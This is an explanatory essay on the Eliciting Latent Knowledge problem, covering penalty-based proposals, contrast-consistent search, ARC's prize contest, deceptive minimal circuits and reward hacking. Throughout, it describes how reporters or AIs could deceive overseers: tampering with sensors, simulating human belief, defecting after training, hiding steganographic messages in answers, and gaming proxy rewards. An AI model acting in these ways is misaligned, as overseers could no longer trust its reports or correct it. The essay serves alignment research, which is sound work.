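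The builder could answer that the penalty for improbable changes should protect familiar concepts. The penalty would help, but a large enough improvement in forecasting would outweigh it. A more promising reply is to use gradient descent only for well-defined topics, such as how transistors behave, and to keep human concepts for everything else. Christiano and colleagues set this idea aside. It isn't clear how the separate models would fit together, or how narrow they would have to be to be safe. In the worst case, an AI could also quickly build a broad model of the world that nobody understands, and people would have a reason to use it because it would be extremely useful.

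Christiano and colleagues don't think the builder is necessarily stuck, because people may be able to understand a net they could never have discovered. Suppose aliens simulating our universe gave us their code, a computer to run it on, and the program that turns it into video. Working out the rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but finding which parts of the code correspond to tables and people might take only a few, because the right match might be obvious once somebody found it. If people could recognise the right match, developers might be able to train a reporter to find it. But Christiano and colleagues want a way for people to recognise it in any net the breaker might propose, and they don't have one.

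### Ontology identification

After four rounds, the builder has a net that makes excellent predictions, and people want to use it to answer questions about diamonds. They can label some examples, but a simple search for a reporter that fits those labels may find a human simulator. The builder is close to where the game started, but now knows that more and better labels won't be enough.

Christiano and colleagues call the remaining problem ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world. The problem is to find how a model's concepts correspond to ours when the model works by inference in a probabilistic model, such as a Bayes net. ARC put this mapping problem at the centre of its announcement. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had worked on versions of it for years, often with a more ambitious aim, such as evaluating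 actions that push the world into unfamiliar states. ARC asks only for correct answers in cases as plain as camera tampering.

The mismatch could take several forms. People might think in terms of solid objects while an AI thinks in terms of atoms. This case is easy to picture, but Christiano and colleagues consider it unlikely. An AI might also use higher-level concepts than ours, such as principles about how ideas spread through a society, and make long-term forecasts without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the AI's internal workings don't resemble anything a person would call a concept. They noted that researchers could recognise some of the structures inside large language models but not others. They also thought it possible that these models mostly use human concepts, and that the mismatch would never cause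 trouble in practice.

How much to conclude from these rounds depends on the standard a method must meet. The breaker's worlds get stranger each round. The first requires only a plan that fools an observer, while the last requires that the best-predicting model have no usable notion of a diamond. A developer who wants a method that usually works therefore has some reason to prefer the later proposals, if they can be made to work at all. Christiano and colleagues say that in practice they would push techniques like debate as far as possible and combine them with deliberately tricky examples, which may have a good chance of catching many bad reporters.

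The breaker also conceded a lot, including honest assistants and a working version of imitative generalisation. The final obstacle is more impressive because it remains even under these assumptions, but solving ontology identification wouldn't show that the assumptions are true. It also wouldn't solve all of ELK, because a predictor might run its own learning or planning processes internally, and these could contain knowledge that a reporter trained on the outer model would miss. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether ontology identification was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

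They kept working on it because it looked like the base case, which any approach to those more complicated predictors would probably have to build on. The labels can't distinguish the two reporters, so the builder's next proposals look at how a reporter computes its answers and penalise features that a human simulator seems likely to have.

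## Repairing a proposal with penalties for complexity, slowness and inconsistency

Even the best dataset left the builder with two reporters that answer every training question identically. A regularizer can still separate them, because it depends on how a reporter computes its answers as well as on what the answers are. With a regularizer in place, gradient descent minimises:

total loss = question-answering loss + *λ* × *R*

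*R* is the penalty and *λ* is its weight, which Christiano and colleagues set to 0.1 in their sample code. They assume that the labels contain no mistakes, so the direct translator and the human simulator have the same question-answering loss, and training ends up with whichever has the lower *R*. The builder therefore needs an *R* that is lower for the translator, no matter how the predictor works.

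The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues does not rule out this repair, because a regularizer distinguishes between reporters with equal training scores. The builder still has to show that the regularizer favours the honest reporter.

### Complexity

The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, while the direct translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept inside the predictor, so the translator could well be simpler. The builder can exploit this by setting *R* to the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters.

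The builder can also train a reporter for one narrow kind of question, such as where the diamonds are. A narrow translator needs rules for only a few concepts, but a narrow simulator still needs most of the human model to answer well. Even one trustworthy narrow reporter would be useful, because developers could require a general reporter to agree with it.

The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The simulator's complexity depends on the human's net, which doesn't change, while the translator may need longer and longer rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulator always takes 1,000,000 bits to describe and the translator takes one bit for every 1,000 nodes in the predictor:

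| Nodes in the predictor | Human simulator | Direct translator | Penalty favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,000,000 bits | 10,000 bits | Translator |
| 1 billion | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Neither |
| 100 billion | 1,000,000 bits | 100,000,000 bits | Simulator |

Raising *λ* doesn't help, because it multiplies both penalties by the same amount.

A translator might need to be more complex when the predictor models the world in finer detail. The rule for counting the people in a room is fairly short if the predictor models solid objects, longer if it models molecules, and longer still if it models atoms or fields. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is unrealistic and that the growth can't go on forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. Their argument is more exact for the Game of Life, where the translator must store the cell pattern of every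 object, so its complexity rises in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator stores only how objects behave, and they expect its complexity to grow more slowly.

Fixing the simulator's size at a million bits favors the breaker. In the later rounds of the game, the bad reporter used the best picture of the world that people could reach with AI assistants. The budget for those assistants grows with the predictor, so a simulator of this kind would grow too. The counterexample still works if the complexity of translation grows faster than the simulator's. That is plausible if human science keeps falling further behind gradient descent, but the argument now depends on a guess about the two growth rates.

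### Computation time

The builder can also penalize slowness by setting *R* to the time the reporter takes to answer a question. The simulator has to do inference across the whole human net to answer even one question, while the translator can look the answer up.

A lookup may take a lot of computation if the predictor has 10 trillion nodes and the answer depends on many of them. If the simulator always took the same time, the breaker could win as before by making the predictor bigger. But the simulator in this game reasons as well as it can, and on a hard problem more thinking may keep improving its answer. The translator can reuse the inference the predictor has already done, and that advantage might grow as the predictor gets bigger.

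The breaker can reply that the training cases may not be hard enough for a speed penalty to favor the translator. The simulator couldn't read an encrypted message, but the predictor probably couldn't either, so the translator would do no better on that question. The builder needs cases that are slow to work out with human concepts, quick to answer from the predictor's calculation, and still possible for someone to label. Translation also has to save the most time for the complexity it adds, since simpler tricks may speed up the simulator just as much.

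Christiano and colleagues see much more hope of overcoming this counterexample than the earlier ones, because they can't rule out that a clever dataset could meet these conditions. They leave finding one as an open research problem.

The builder also can't push a pure speed penalty too far, because the quickest way to answer the training questions may be a table of memorised answers, which is useless on new questions. To prevent this, the builder has to penalise size as well, and then the translator's growth becomes a problem again.

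### Whether the fastest program can be deceptive

Researchers asked a more general version of this question in 2018, when they were worried about what Christiano called a daemon, a program with its own goals that predicts well only because doing so currently serves those goals. If circumstances change, it may start making "predictions" that help it at its users' expense.

Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, conjectured that the fastest way to solve a problem never involves a daemon. To make this more precise, he asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit (a network of logic gates) that solves a problem could be a daemon. Intuitively it couldn't, because if some of the gates work out the answer to "Should I predict well?", one could delete them and wire in "yes". The new circuit would be smaller, and it could never decide to predict badly.

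Christiano saw two obstacles to proving this. Nobody had a clear enough definition of a daemon, and a circuit's parts can be extremely tangled. In the worst case, the daemon could be cryptographically scrambled, and no efficient procedure could produce the smaller circuit from the original, so a proof would have to show that the smaller circuit exists without giving a practical way to build it. He didn't think the question mattered much in itself, because almost all realistic training strongly favours simple programs, but he hoped that answering it would produce concepts useful for harder problems.

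*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) argues that the conjecture fails. It first explains why favouring simple programs is dangerous. The simplest program for a complex task may be a short but powerful optimiser with a simple goal, and most simple goals aren't the ones its developers want. It may still do well in training so that the developers select it, and then defect later. But such a program has to spend time checking whether training is over, and a program that simply does the task doesn't. This suggests that strong pressure for speed might remove the optimiser.

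Hubinger's counterexample uses programs that do their own machine learning:

1. Take a large set of tasks, such as "classify this image using this training data". Suppose the smallest circuit that does well on average across the set works by training a model on the data it receives and then running that model.
2. Suppose that on at least one of these tasks the model it trains is deceptive.
3. Combine the tasks into a single task that starts by selecting one of them. Doing well on the combined task is the same as doing well on average across the set, so the same circuit is the smallest.
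4. The combined task includes the bad case, so its smallest circuit produces deceptive behaviour.

The fastest search for a model doesn't necessarily find the fastest model. The pressure for speed applies to the whole circuit, which may satisfy it by quickly finding a simple model. Hubinger calls this the problem of forwarding the guarantee. If developers could find an objective that made the circuit search only for smallest circuits, they might avoid the counterexample.

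One commenter noticed that the proof never uses anything about deception, so the steps would still work if you replaced "deceptive" with any other property. The formal part also doesn't need the circuit to search for a model. Hubinger agreed that the result was more general, but said the story about learning gives a reason to believe the assumptions in steps 1 and 2.

Another commenter doubted step 1. People train image classifiers because they can't write a direct program, but such a program would run faster if they could find one. The commenter argued that if selecting for speed removes unnecessary reasoning about deception, it should also remove an unnecessary search. Hubinger replied that one kind of direct program, a giant lookup table, would do better at first but would grow with every new task, while a learning algorithm would not. He would be surprised, for example, if something like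 gradient descent weren't the fastest way to find the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. The commenter agreed that a lookup table would do worse on an unlimited set of tasks, but still expected a collection of good rules of thumb to beat a general search.

The formal argument is sound but conditional, and the disagreement about it is over what the fastest programs for diverse tasks look like. Hubinger concluded that a speed penalty can't be a complete solution, though it might be part of one.

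### Late variables

The builder's next penalty depends on which parts of the predictor a reporter uses. The predictor calculates its variables in some order, and the forecast video comes last. It is suspicious if a reporter needs that last variable, because the translator should be able to use the variables for the diamond itself, which the predictor worked out on the way to the video. The builder can therefore set:

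*R* = computation needed to produce every variable the reporter reads + the reporter's own computation

Without the second term, a reporter could read only the inputs and redo all of the predictor's work itself.

Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and steals the diamond, and long afterwards the screen visibly rips. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has worked out that the theft happens. The simulator has to wait for the rest of the video, because viewers realise what happened only when the screen rips.

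The breaker looks for a case where this order is reversed, so that what people will believe is settled before what is true. A careful robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. After the tampering, it is already clear that viewers won't believe the diamond is gone, but still unclear whether the robber will steal it.

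A reporter penalized for slowness should stop once it has a good enough answer. The builder wants it to stop when it finds an argument that the diamond will really be there, but it can stop sooner if it also accepts arguments that people will believe the diamond is there. If this shortcut ever saves time during training, the result can be a reporter that uses it, and that reporter will answer that the diamond is safe as soon as the robber has tampered with the camera. The vault's AI might also choose this kind of tampering, because it could be the only kind that gets past the reporter.

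The penalty does stop a plain human simulator from winning, and the bad reporter that wins instead must contain some means of finding real diamonds in the predictor, because it sometimes stops for honest reasons. Christiano and colleagues wondered whether imitative generalisation could make the reporter's tricks visible to people, who would then keep the translation and discard the shortcuts. They thought it plausible that better penalties would force bad reporters to contain a translator in this way, but gave it less than a 50% chance.

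### Fitting many predictors

To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, the direct translator might test whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal. This works only if those nodes represent the right things, so the translator would give meaningless answers with almost any other predictor. The simulator only has to find the video, so it works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way.

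The builder could therefore penalise flexibility, with *R* = log(number of predictors that the reporter works well with). Nobody can count these predictors directly, so Christiano and colleagues estimate how easy they are to find:

1. Give each predictor a cost, equal to how implausible the reporter's answers look to a human when paired with it, plus the sum of the squares of the predictor's parameters.
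2. Start from the real predictor and search for an alternative with the lowest cost.
3. Set *R* to the real predictor's cost minus the alternative's cost, plus a penalty for the reporter's own complexity.

If a much simpler predictor would serve the reporter just as well, the gap in step 3 is large. The idea is that the translator's parameters reveal a lot about the predictor because they describe how human concepts correspond to it. The check in step 1 has to cover probabilities as well as individual answers. Otherwise the search will settle on a predictor in which nothing interesting ever happens, because each of its answers looks plausible.

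A bad reporter can get around this by memorising its intended predictor. Before each answer, it compares a few random details of the predictor with its memorised copy. It outputs nonsense if they don't match, and otherwise answers like a human simulator. It therefore works with exactly one predictor, and the checks take little time. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a report on a contest for new proposals, includes a variant that also penalises reporters that are almost consistent with many predictors.

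Memorising should take many parameters, but it won't if the predictor is simple to describe. A model of physics may contain a huge number of atoms that all obey the same few laws, just as the Game of Life has three rules and a grid of any size. Such a predictor has enough nodes to defeat the penalties on complexity and time, and a short enough description to defeat this penalty too.

A builder could object that a good predictor also has to describe the starting conditions, including where people are and how they think, which is far from simple. Christiano and colleagues reply that both reporters already describe how people answer questions, so this part of the predictor gives the translator no advantage, though they say the question isn't completely settled.

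Hubinger pointed out a cheaper cheat, in which the reporter memorises only the predictor's size and talks nonsense if it meets a smaller one. The search in step 2 then can't find anything simpler. His repair, from 2022, measures how much information it takes to identify the real predictor once you know that it works with a given reporter. Knowing its size barely helps, because a huge number of predictors have that size. If size means the number of logic gates, the translator wins when:

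size of translator < size of simulator + size of the predictor apart from its model of humans

If the last term is 20 million gates, the translator can be almost 20 million gates larger than the simulator and still be preferred, whereas with a plain size penalty it can't be larger at all. Memorising gates doesn't lower the simulator's penalty, because each gate it checks adds at least one gate to the reporter and saves only one in identifying the predictor.

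This narrows the counterexample but doesn't eliminate it. The breaker can still suppose that the translator is far larger than the predictor, or that some test could identify the whole predictor from a small part of it. Such a test would have to meet several demanding conditions, but Hubinger couldn't rule it out.

### Inconsistency across situations

So far the builder has judged each answer separately. A simulator gives answers that are meant to be convincing one case at a time, so people might catch it by comparing its answers across many cases. For example, if two plans are almost the same but the tampering is obvious in only one, a simulator will report tampering only in that one.

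Christiano and colleagues also give a subtler example, with deliberately unrealistic numbers. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops them. The vault stops the robber 1% of the time, and another 1% of the time it tampers with the sensors so that everything looks normal. Some plans have a harmless-looking feature, such as repeatedly accessing one place in memory, which can corrupt the memory nearby. The predictor accounts for this and puts the chance of tampering at 49% when the feature is present. People notice the feature but still put the chance at 1%.

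When the feature is present, the predictor therefore forecasts that the diamond will look safe about half the time. The simulator explains each of these videos as a person would. To a person, a successful defence and tampering are equally likely explanations, and either is enough by itself, so there is no need to suppose both. Over many cases, the two reporters say:

| | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if unrelated |
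|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | Under 1% | About 6% |
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | About 0.5% | About 0.5% |

In the simulator's answers, tampering and a safe diamond appear together less often than chance would predict, for no physical reason. The two might also be related in a real vault, perhaps because it has the resources for only one of them, but the simulator would still exaggerate the relationship. The builder can run the predictor on many inputs, count how often each combination of answers comes up, and set *R* to how implausible people find the resulting pattern.

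A bad reporter must now give consistent answers without knowing which cases people will compare. Christiano and colleagues relate this to a result in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. A questioner with limited resources can check many more claims by questioning two provers who can't confer than by questioning one. The builder hopes that honesty will become the easiest way to be consistent.

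The breaker has to show that cheating is possible and that a simple, fast reporter can do it. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some cheating strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. In the example, a reporter could start with the simulator's answers, look for pairs of events that will seem suspiciously related, and adjust its answers to offset the apparent relationship. It might then look more consistent than the honest reporter.

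To make these adjustments, it needs to know where people's expectations are wrong. Finding out by running the predictor many times would be slow, so the breaker supposes that a model of intermediate size makes the same corrections. If the human's net has size *N*, the intermediate model could have size 2*N* and the predictor size 1,000,000,000,000*N*. If the computation needed to run a model is proportional to its size, a billion runs of the intermediate model would take 0.2% as much computation as one run of the predictor.

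Christiano and colleagues call their general argument against this proposal "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some consistency check would give the translator a large advantage in computation. They never write out the cheating strategy precisely or show that it gets a low loss. The proposal is therefore much less thoroughly ruled out than training on easy questions, where the breaker could say exactly what the bad reporter computes and why it fits the data.

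They were most excited about a vaguer extension that would look at why a reporter is consistent. Suppose people expect that a diamond in the room at ten minutes will probably still be there at eleven. In the simplest case, the predictor has one unit for each fact and a strong connection between them. That connection explains why a translator's answers agree, whereas a simulator's answers agree because it searches for a story that people will find consistent. A penalty could favour the first kind of explanation, but they had no good definition of a "reason" to base it on.

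### Using several imperfect penalties

Their first impression was that the core of the problem was finding any training objective that favors the translator. By the end of these rounds they had several techniques that did so in the simplest version of the counterexample, and it was no longer clear to them that there was any fundamental difficulty.

For an emergency in which a powerful AI suddenly had to be made safe, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests training many reporters with different penalties and data, and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them describes tampering. A reporter that does well in training and fails elsewhere has probably learned something like human simulation. An alarming answer that a human observer wouldn't have given is probably worth believing, even if only one reporter gives it and all the others disagree. This stops working if developers reward the reporters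 for being alarming or disagreeing with each other.

Only one reporter has to notice each problem, so a penalty that works most of the time is still useful, and one that accidentally favours the simulator does less harm. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says these methods might well work in practice for ontology identification, but would almost certainly break down for models large enough to run their own learning or planning processes.

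### Contrast-consistent search

In 2022, Burns and colleagues tested consistency on real language models. Their method, contrast-consistent search, doesn't use any labelled answers, so it is like keeping the penalty and dropping the question-answering loss. It works as follows:

1. Take a yes-or-no question and write it out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no".
2. Run the language model on both versions and record its internal activity.
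3. Train a probe, a small classifier that turns this activity into a score between 0 and 1, intended to be the probability that the answer is right.

If *p*₊ is the probe's score for the "yes" version and *p*₋ its score for the "no" version, the training minimises the average over all questions of:

(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first part is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of opposite claims should. The second part stops the probe from scoring everything 0.5. Burns and colleagues reported that the method beat asking the models directly by 4% on average, across six models and ten sets of questions.

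But many properties besides truth come in opposites. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can get a perfect loss by detecting any yes-or-no property of a question. Suppose the property *h* is either 1 or 0, and the probe scores the "yes" version *h* and the "no" version 1 − *h*. The first part of the loss is then (*h* − *h*)² = 0. One of the two scores is always 0, so the second part is 0 as well. A probe that detects whether a film review mentions a dog therefore gets the same perfect loss as one that detects whether the review is positive.

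The proof doesn't show which property a probe will find in practice. A small probe can only pick up features that the model represents in a suitable way, and truth might have been the easiest one to find. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, it often wasn't. When they added one of two irrelevant words at random to each prompt, the probe learned which word was there. When they added a character's opinion, the probe could learn the opinion instead of the right answer. They concluded that such methods find whatever feature is most prominent, and they expected future unsupervised methods to also have difficulty separating what a model knows from what a simulated character believes.

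The 2026 experiments by Canavan and colleagues support that expectation. Even the techniques that train on easy questions were unreliable, so simply adding some labelled data isn't a dependable fix.

These results count most heavily against checking only how "yes" and "no" answers to the same question relate. ARC's consistency penalty would compare answers to different questions across many situations, and the builder could also penalize slow reporters. A reporter that followed a character's opinion would then have to avoid contradicting itself in all of those situations, and do so quickly. None of these experiments tested the two penalties together.

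## Widening a counterexample to a whole family of methods

A counterexample to one exact proposal is of limited use, because the builder may escape it by changing a detail. To find out which other proposals it rules out, the breaker can remove details one at a time and check whether the counterexample still works. If removing a detail stops it from working, the counterexample depends on that detail. Every other proposal with that detail probably fails too, and the builder should next try the most similar proposal without it.

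### Adding sensors to the vault

In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano went through several ideas for catching tampering. The center had not yet settled on a way to sort proposals. In the simplest idea, developers install extra cameras and microphones and never ask the AI to predict what these will record. People see the extra recordings before they label the training examples, so they may notice tampering that the main camera missed.

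Christiano's counterexample is a human simulator that predicts all the recordings, including the extra ones, and works out what a person would conclude from them. The AI might notice the extra sensors or guess where people would put them. If it isn't sure that a sensor exists, it can still predict what it would show.

This argument holds for any number, type and placement of sensors, provided the AI can predict what the labellers will see and some tampering would still fool them. A builder can attack the second condition by giving the labellers far more evidence. For example, developers could install sensors at random, train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description, and then use it to predict the readings of thousands of imaginary sensors.

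But every sensor in the training data existed. If the AI knows which sensors exist, it may conclude from a description of one that doesn't exist only that somebody typed something odd, and its prediction may reflect that. There may also be tampering that no sensor would reveal. Christiano imagines tiny machines that take the objects in the room apart and replace them with imitations. If someone cracked an egg to test whether it was real, the machines could produce the sound and the yolk.

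People could also run experiments afterwards, with another AI suggesting what to try. That AI might suggest an experiment that itself tampers with the sensors, which would make even a safe vault look suspicious. The builder might reply that exposing old tampering should take fewer steps than creating new tampering, so only a short experiment that turns up a problem should count. Christiano shows how this could fail by supposing that tampering which took 10*N* + 100 steps takes *N* steps to expose. If the AI used 200 steps to tamper, 10 are enough to expose it. If it used 2,100, exposing it takes 200, but creating a problem from scratch takes little more than 100, so the most thoroughly corrupted vault looks no worse than an untouched one.

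Developers might instead look for plans that resemble obvious tampering. An AI that can make the camera show an intact diamond could presumably, with slightly different actions, make it show something physically impossible. But suppose the AI first installs a device that cuts power to its own motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a code it chose in advance. Changing any of those actions then prevents any tampering, so the plan doesn't resemble obvious tampering.

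Christiano claimed only that these failures are possible and made no attempt to estimate how likely they are.

### The contest of early 2022

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited the public to play the builder. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a proposal that would force the breaker to come up with a new counterexample.

To make clear what counted as new, ARC combined its earlier counterexamples into one very unfavourable world with nine features. In this world, the conditions that had defeated earlier proposals all hold at once. For example, direct translation can be arbitrarily complex and slow while simulating a human is simple and fast, and some kinds of tampering go undetected in every later experiment. Entrants had to propose a method that would work there, or argue that some of the features were impossible or contradicted one another.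 A penalty that met the objection about complexity but not the one about speed was therefore no longer enough.

ARC also described a general strategy for the breaker, which it called "get what you train for". If a method trains a model to minimise some loss, the breaker imagines a model that chooses its answers to minimise exactly that loss. Entrants could play breaker as well, by describing a broad category of ideas and giving a new counterexample to the whole category.

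The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. It grouped about 90% of the entries into families according to the counterexample that ruled them out. The prize-winning proposals had got past the existing counterexamples, and ARC described a new counterexample for each of the winning families.

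ARC had already considered most of the approaches, and said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. Entrants worked from the same report and the same nine features, which probably explains some of the overlap.

### Rewarding informative answers

A direct translator can answer differently about two plans that lead to identical videos, but a human simulator can't. So some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more.

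The breaker's reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. It lists the situations that a person would consider possible after seeing the video, picks one at random and describes it. Its answers vary a lot but have nothing to do with whether the diamond is there. This counterexample needs no new assumption about the world, so the best of these proposals received only honorable mentions.

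A better version rewards answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal activity. If the second AI has limited computing power, it can't do much with a description chosen at random. The breaker's next counterexample is a reporter that hides a message in its answers (steganography), either through wording or by making up answers to questions that people can't check. If the true answer to some kind of question is "no" 90% of the time, an honest answer carries about 0.47 bits of information on average, but a made-up answer can carry a full bit.

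Builders can limit the reporter to a few possible answers, so that it can't choose its own wording, and can require its answers to different questions to be consistent. The reporter then has to invent a complete, believable situation and encode its message in the choice of situation. It could put the message in details that nothing else depends on, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers can avoid asking about irrelevant details like that. But when tampering is possible, the video leaves many relevant details open, including whether any tampering happened.

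ARC awarded prizes to proposals that could be defeated only in this way, because it considered the existence of such an efficient code a substantial extra assumption. So the stronger counterexample defeats more proposals but is less certain to be possible.

This counterexample depends on the second AI, which has to learn the code. The nearest proposal without a second AI would reward answers that help a person predict the rest of the video. An ordinary human simulator does well under that proposal without any code, since it has already looked at the whole video and describes a world that works the way the person expects. Penalising the simulator for the extra computation leads back to the counterexample of the careful robber.

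### Checking whether the reporter resembles a human model

A human simulator contains a model of how people think, so developers could build another model known to predict human behaviour and penalise reporters that resemble it. They could instead measure the smallest change that would make a reporter predict human behaviour well.

The breaker scrambles the simulator, rewriting it so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can understand how it works. Cryptographers study ways to do this to programs. A strong form, indistinguishability obfuscation, was widely considered plausible at the time of the contest, and ARC thought much simpler scrambling would defeat the specific proposals it received. A scrambled simulator answers questions as before, but adapting it to any other task is no easier than building a human model from scratch. Scrambling makes it larger and slower, but in the contest's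 world the direct translator can be larger and slower still.

The same counterexample defeats the penalty on reporters that are almost consistent with many predictors. That penalty doesn't involve human models, but it also depends on how easily one reporter can be turned into another, and scrambling makes this difficult. The methods in this family therefore all rely on easy modification, and a breaker who described them as "comparisons with human models" would have missed some of them.

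A developer might reasonably object that gradient descent is unlikely to produce a cryptographically scrambled program by accident. The breaker can answer that the penalty rewards scrambling, though this doesn't show that training would find such a program. Under the worst-case standard, the counterexample stands as long as nothing rules that outcome out.

### Limiting what the reporter can read

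The builder has already tried penalising reporters that use the predictor's later variables. Many entrants proposed other limits, and ARC divided them into three kinds.

Some proposals let the reporter choose which parts of the predictor to read, but penalise it for each one. This fails when the reporter can tell what people will believe from a few parts but needs many more to tell what is true, which is essentially the case of the careful robber. In one variation, developers train another model to reconstruct the video from whatever the reporter has read, and penalise the reporter if the reconstruction succeeds. ARC said the counterexamples to these versions were technically different but had identical structure, so it was unclear whether such an entry deserved a prize.

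Others let the reporter read only a small, fixed set of the predictor's parts for each question. This would work if the predictor always stored the same kind of fact in the same place, as a simulated grid does. But a predictor might keep a list of claims in its own language, in whatever order it inferred them. No fixed set of parts would then reliably contain the answer, and the builder would have to go back to letting the reporter choose which parts to read.

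A third group of proposals shows each reporter a random selection of the predictor's parts, in the hope that some selections allow translation but not simulation. Suppose, for example, that translation needs 60% of the parts and simulation works with any 5%. Then any selection large enough for an honest reporter to translate is also large enough for a dishonest one to simulate.

These cases cover most ways of giving the reporter a subset of the predictor's parts. Some entrants instead proposed training a model to compress the predictor's state into a summary that could answer questions but couldn't be used to reconstruct the video. In the breaker's counterexample, the compressor works out what a person would believe and stores only that, which saves space because it discards everything that means nothing to people. ARC wasn't sure that any realistic amount of computation would be enough for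 this, and thought that this kind of compression did make a bad reporter's job harder.

### Growing the reporter along with the predictor

For a simple enough predictor, honest translation may be the easiest way to answer questions. Developers could therefore train a series of gradually stronger predictors *M*₁, *M*₂, …, *M*ₙ, each with its own reporter, and penalise each reporter only for how much it differs from the previous one. If staying honest takes a 10,000-bit update at each step and switching to a human simulator takes 1,000,000 bits, the reporter should stay honest. ARC noted that this resembles a common view among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because doing so takes only small updates.

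The breaker supposes that the predictor discovers a completely different way of modelling the world. In the Game of Life, for example, it might start by tracking objects and later begin simulating cells. At first, the new model might contribute only 1% of each forecast, so the predictor changes smoothly. But the reporter needs a new set of rules to translate it, however little it contributes. If those rules take 5,000,000 bits and a human simulator takes 1,000,000, adding the simulator is simpler. The reporter is then honest about some of what the predictor knows and dishonest about the rest.

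A builder could hope that the predictor contains its own translator between the two ways of thinking, which the reporter could reuse. ARC replied that translation is already more complex than either way of forecasting in the contest's world, so the predictor would probably improve faster by using the bits a translator would need to expand the new way instead. The counterexample doesn't apply to a series of predictors that never jumps from one way of thinking to the other, and experiments on real networks might show how often such jumps happen.

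The table gives a few of the other ideas ARC received.

| Proposal | Why it might help | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise answers that change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes a little | A simulator changes its answer abruptly once a trick becomes too quick for the camera to catch | The predictor may store facts as sentences, and inserting "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning |
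| Alter the predictor's state until the reporter changes one answer, then check its other answers | A change to a real fact should have sensible consequences | The reporter reads the alteration as a coded instruction and simulates a person's answers to match |
| Train in simulations where developers know the truth | Labels are right even when people would be fooled | Realistic enough simulations may be too hard to build, and honesty in them may not carry over |
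| Train on increasingly careful human judges | The reporter may extrapolate to the truth | It may extrapolate to a slightly more careful judge who still misses some tampering |

### One assumption behind many refutations

Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating honestly. ARC uses this assumption against random answers, scrambled simulators, chains of reporters and several smaller families. New proposals are therefore easy to defeat, because the breaker rarely needs a new kind of predictor. But if translation turned out never to be much more complex or slower than simulation, many rejected proposals would become promising again at once.

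A count of defeated proposals can therefore exaggerate the evidence. If a hundred refutations all depend on the same premise, someone who doubts that premise has reason to reject all of them. ARC also acknowledged that its sorting involved fuzzy judgement calls and slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest.

### Proof that behaviour alone doesn't reveal preferences

A mathematical proof can show exactly which methods belong to a family that fails. For example, inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out what people want by watching what they do, so that an AI can pursue the same thing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of watching is enough by itself.

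They describe a person with two components. A reward function *R* represents what the person wants, and a planner *p* turns wants into behaviour, including any mistakes and biases. The observed behaviour is π = *p*(*R*). For any behaviour π and any reward function *R*, some planner produces π from *R*, such as one that produces π no matter what the person wants.

This isn't surprising, and the usual remedy in statistics is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Suppose *p* and *R* are the right explanation. Define a new planner by −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), which does the opposite of what its reward would suggest. Then:

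−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

Someone who wants chocolate and buys it behaves the same way as someone who hates chocolate but always fails to avoid it. Describing the second person takes only a few extra symbols, so we can't distinguish them by preferring the simpler explanation. Other bad explanations are among the simplest available, such as that the person is perfectly rational and their only goal is to do whatever they actually do.

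The proof assumes the learner already knows the person's behaviour perfectly, so collecting more data can't help. It also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct explanation is more complex than the bad ones, because it would have to include many precise facts about human bias. The argument about reversed preferences doesn't depend on this conjecture.

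The theorem rules out only methods whose designers make no assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and think people must share some of them because they often agree about one another's preferences. They hoped that a few such assumptions would be enough to work out the rest from data.

### Proof that a safe proxy must be almost perfect

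Reward hacking happens when a system does well on the reward its developers measure and badly on what they actually want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy reward is immune to it. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, or ways of behaving, that the rewards rank in opposite orders. If *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the average totals that a policy earns under each reward, the condition is that for some policies π and π′:

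*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where cleaning each room is worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner prefers the reverse. If the proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the owner, so it is safe.

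The proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Tossing a coin and cleaning the attic only on heads averages 0.5 on both. The coin toss therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though the owner prefers the clean kitchen.

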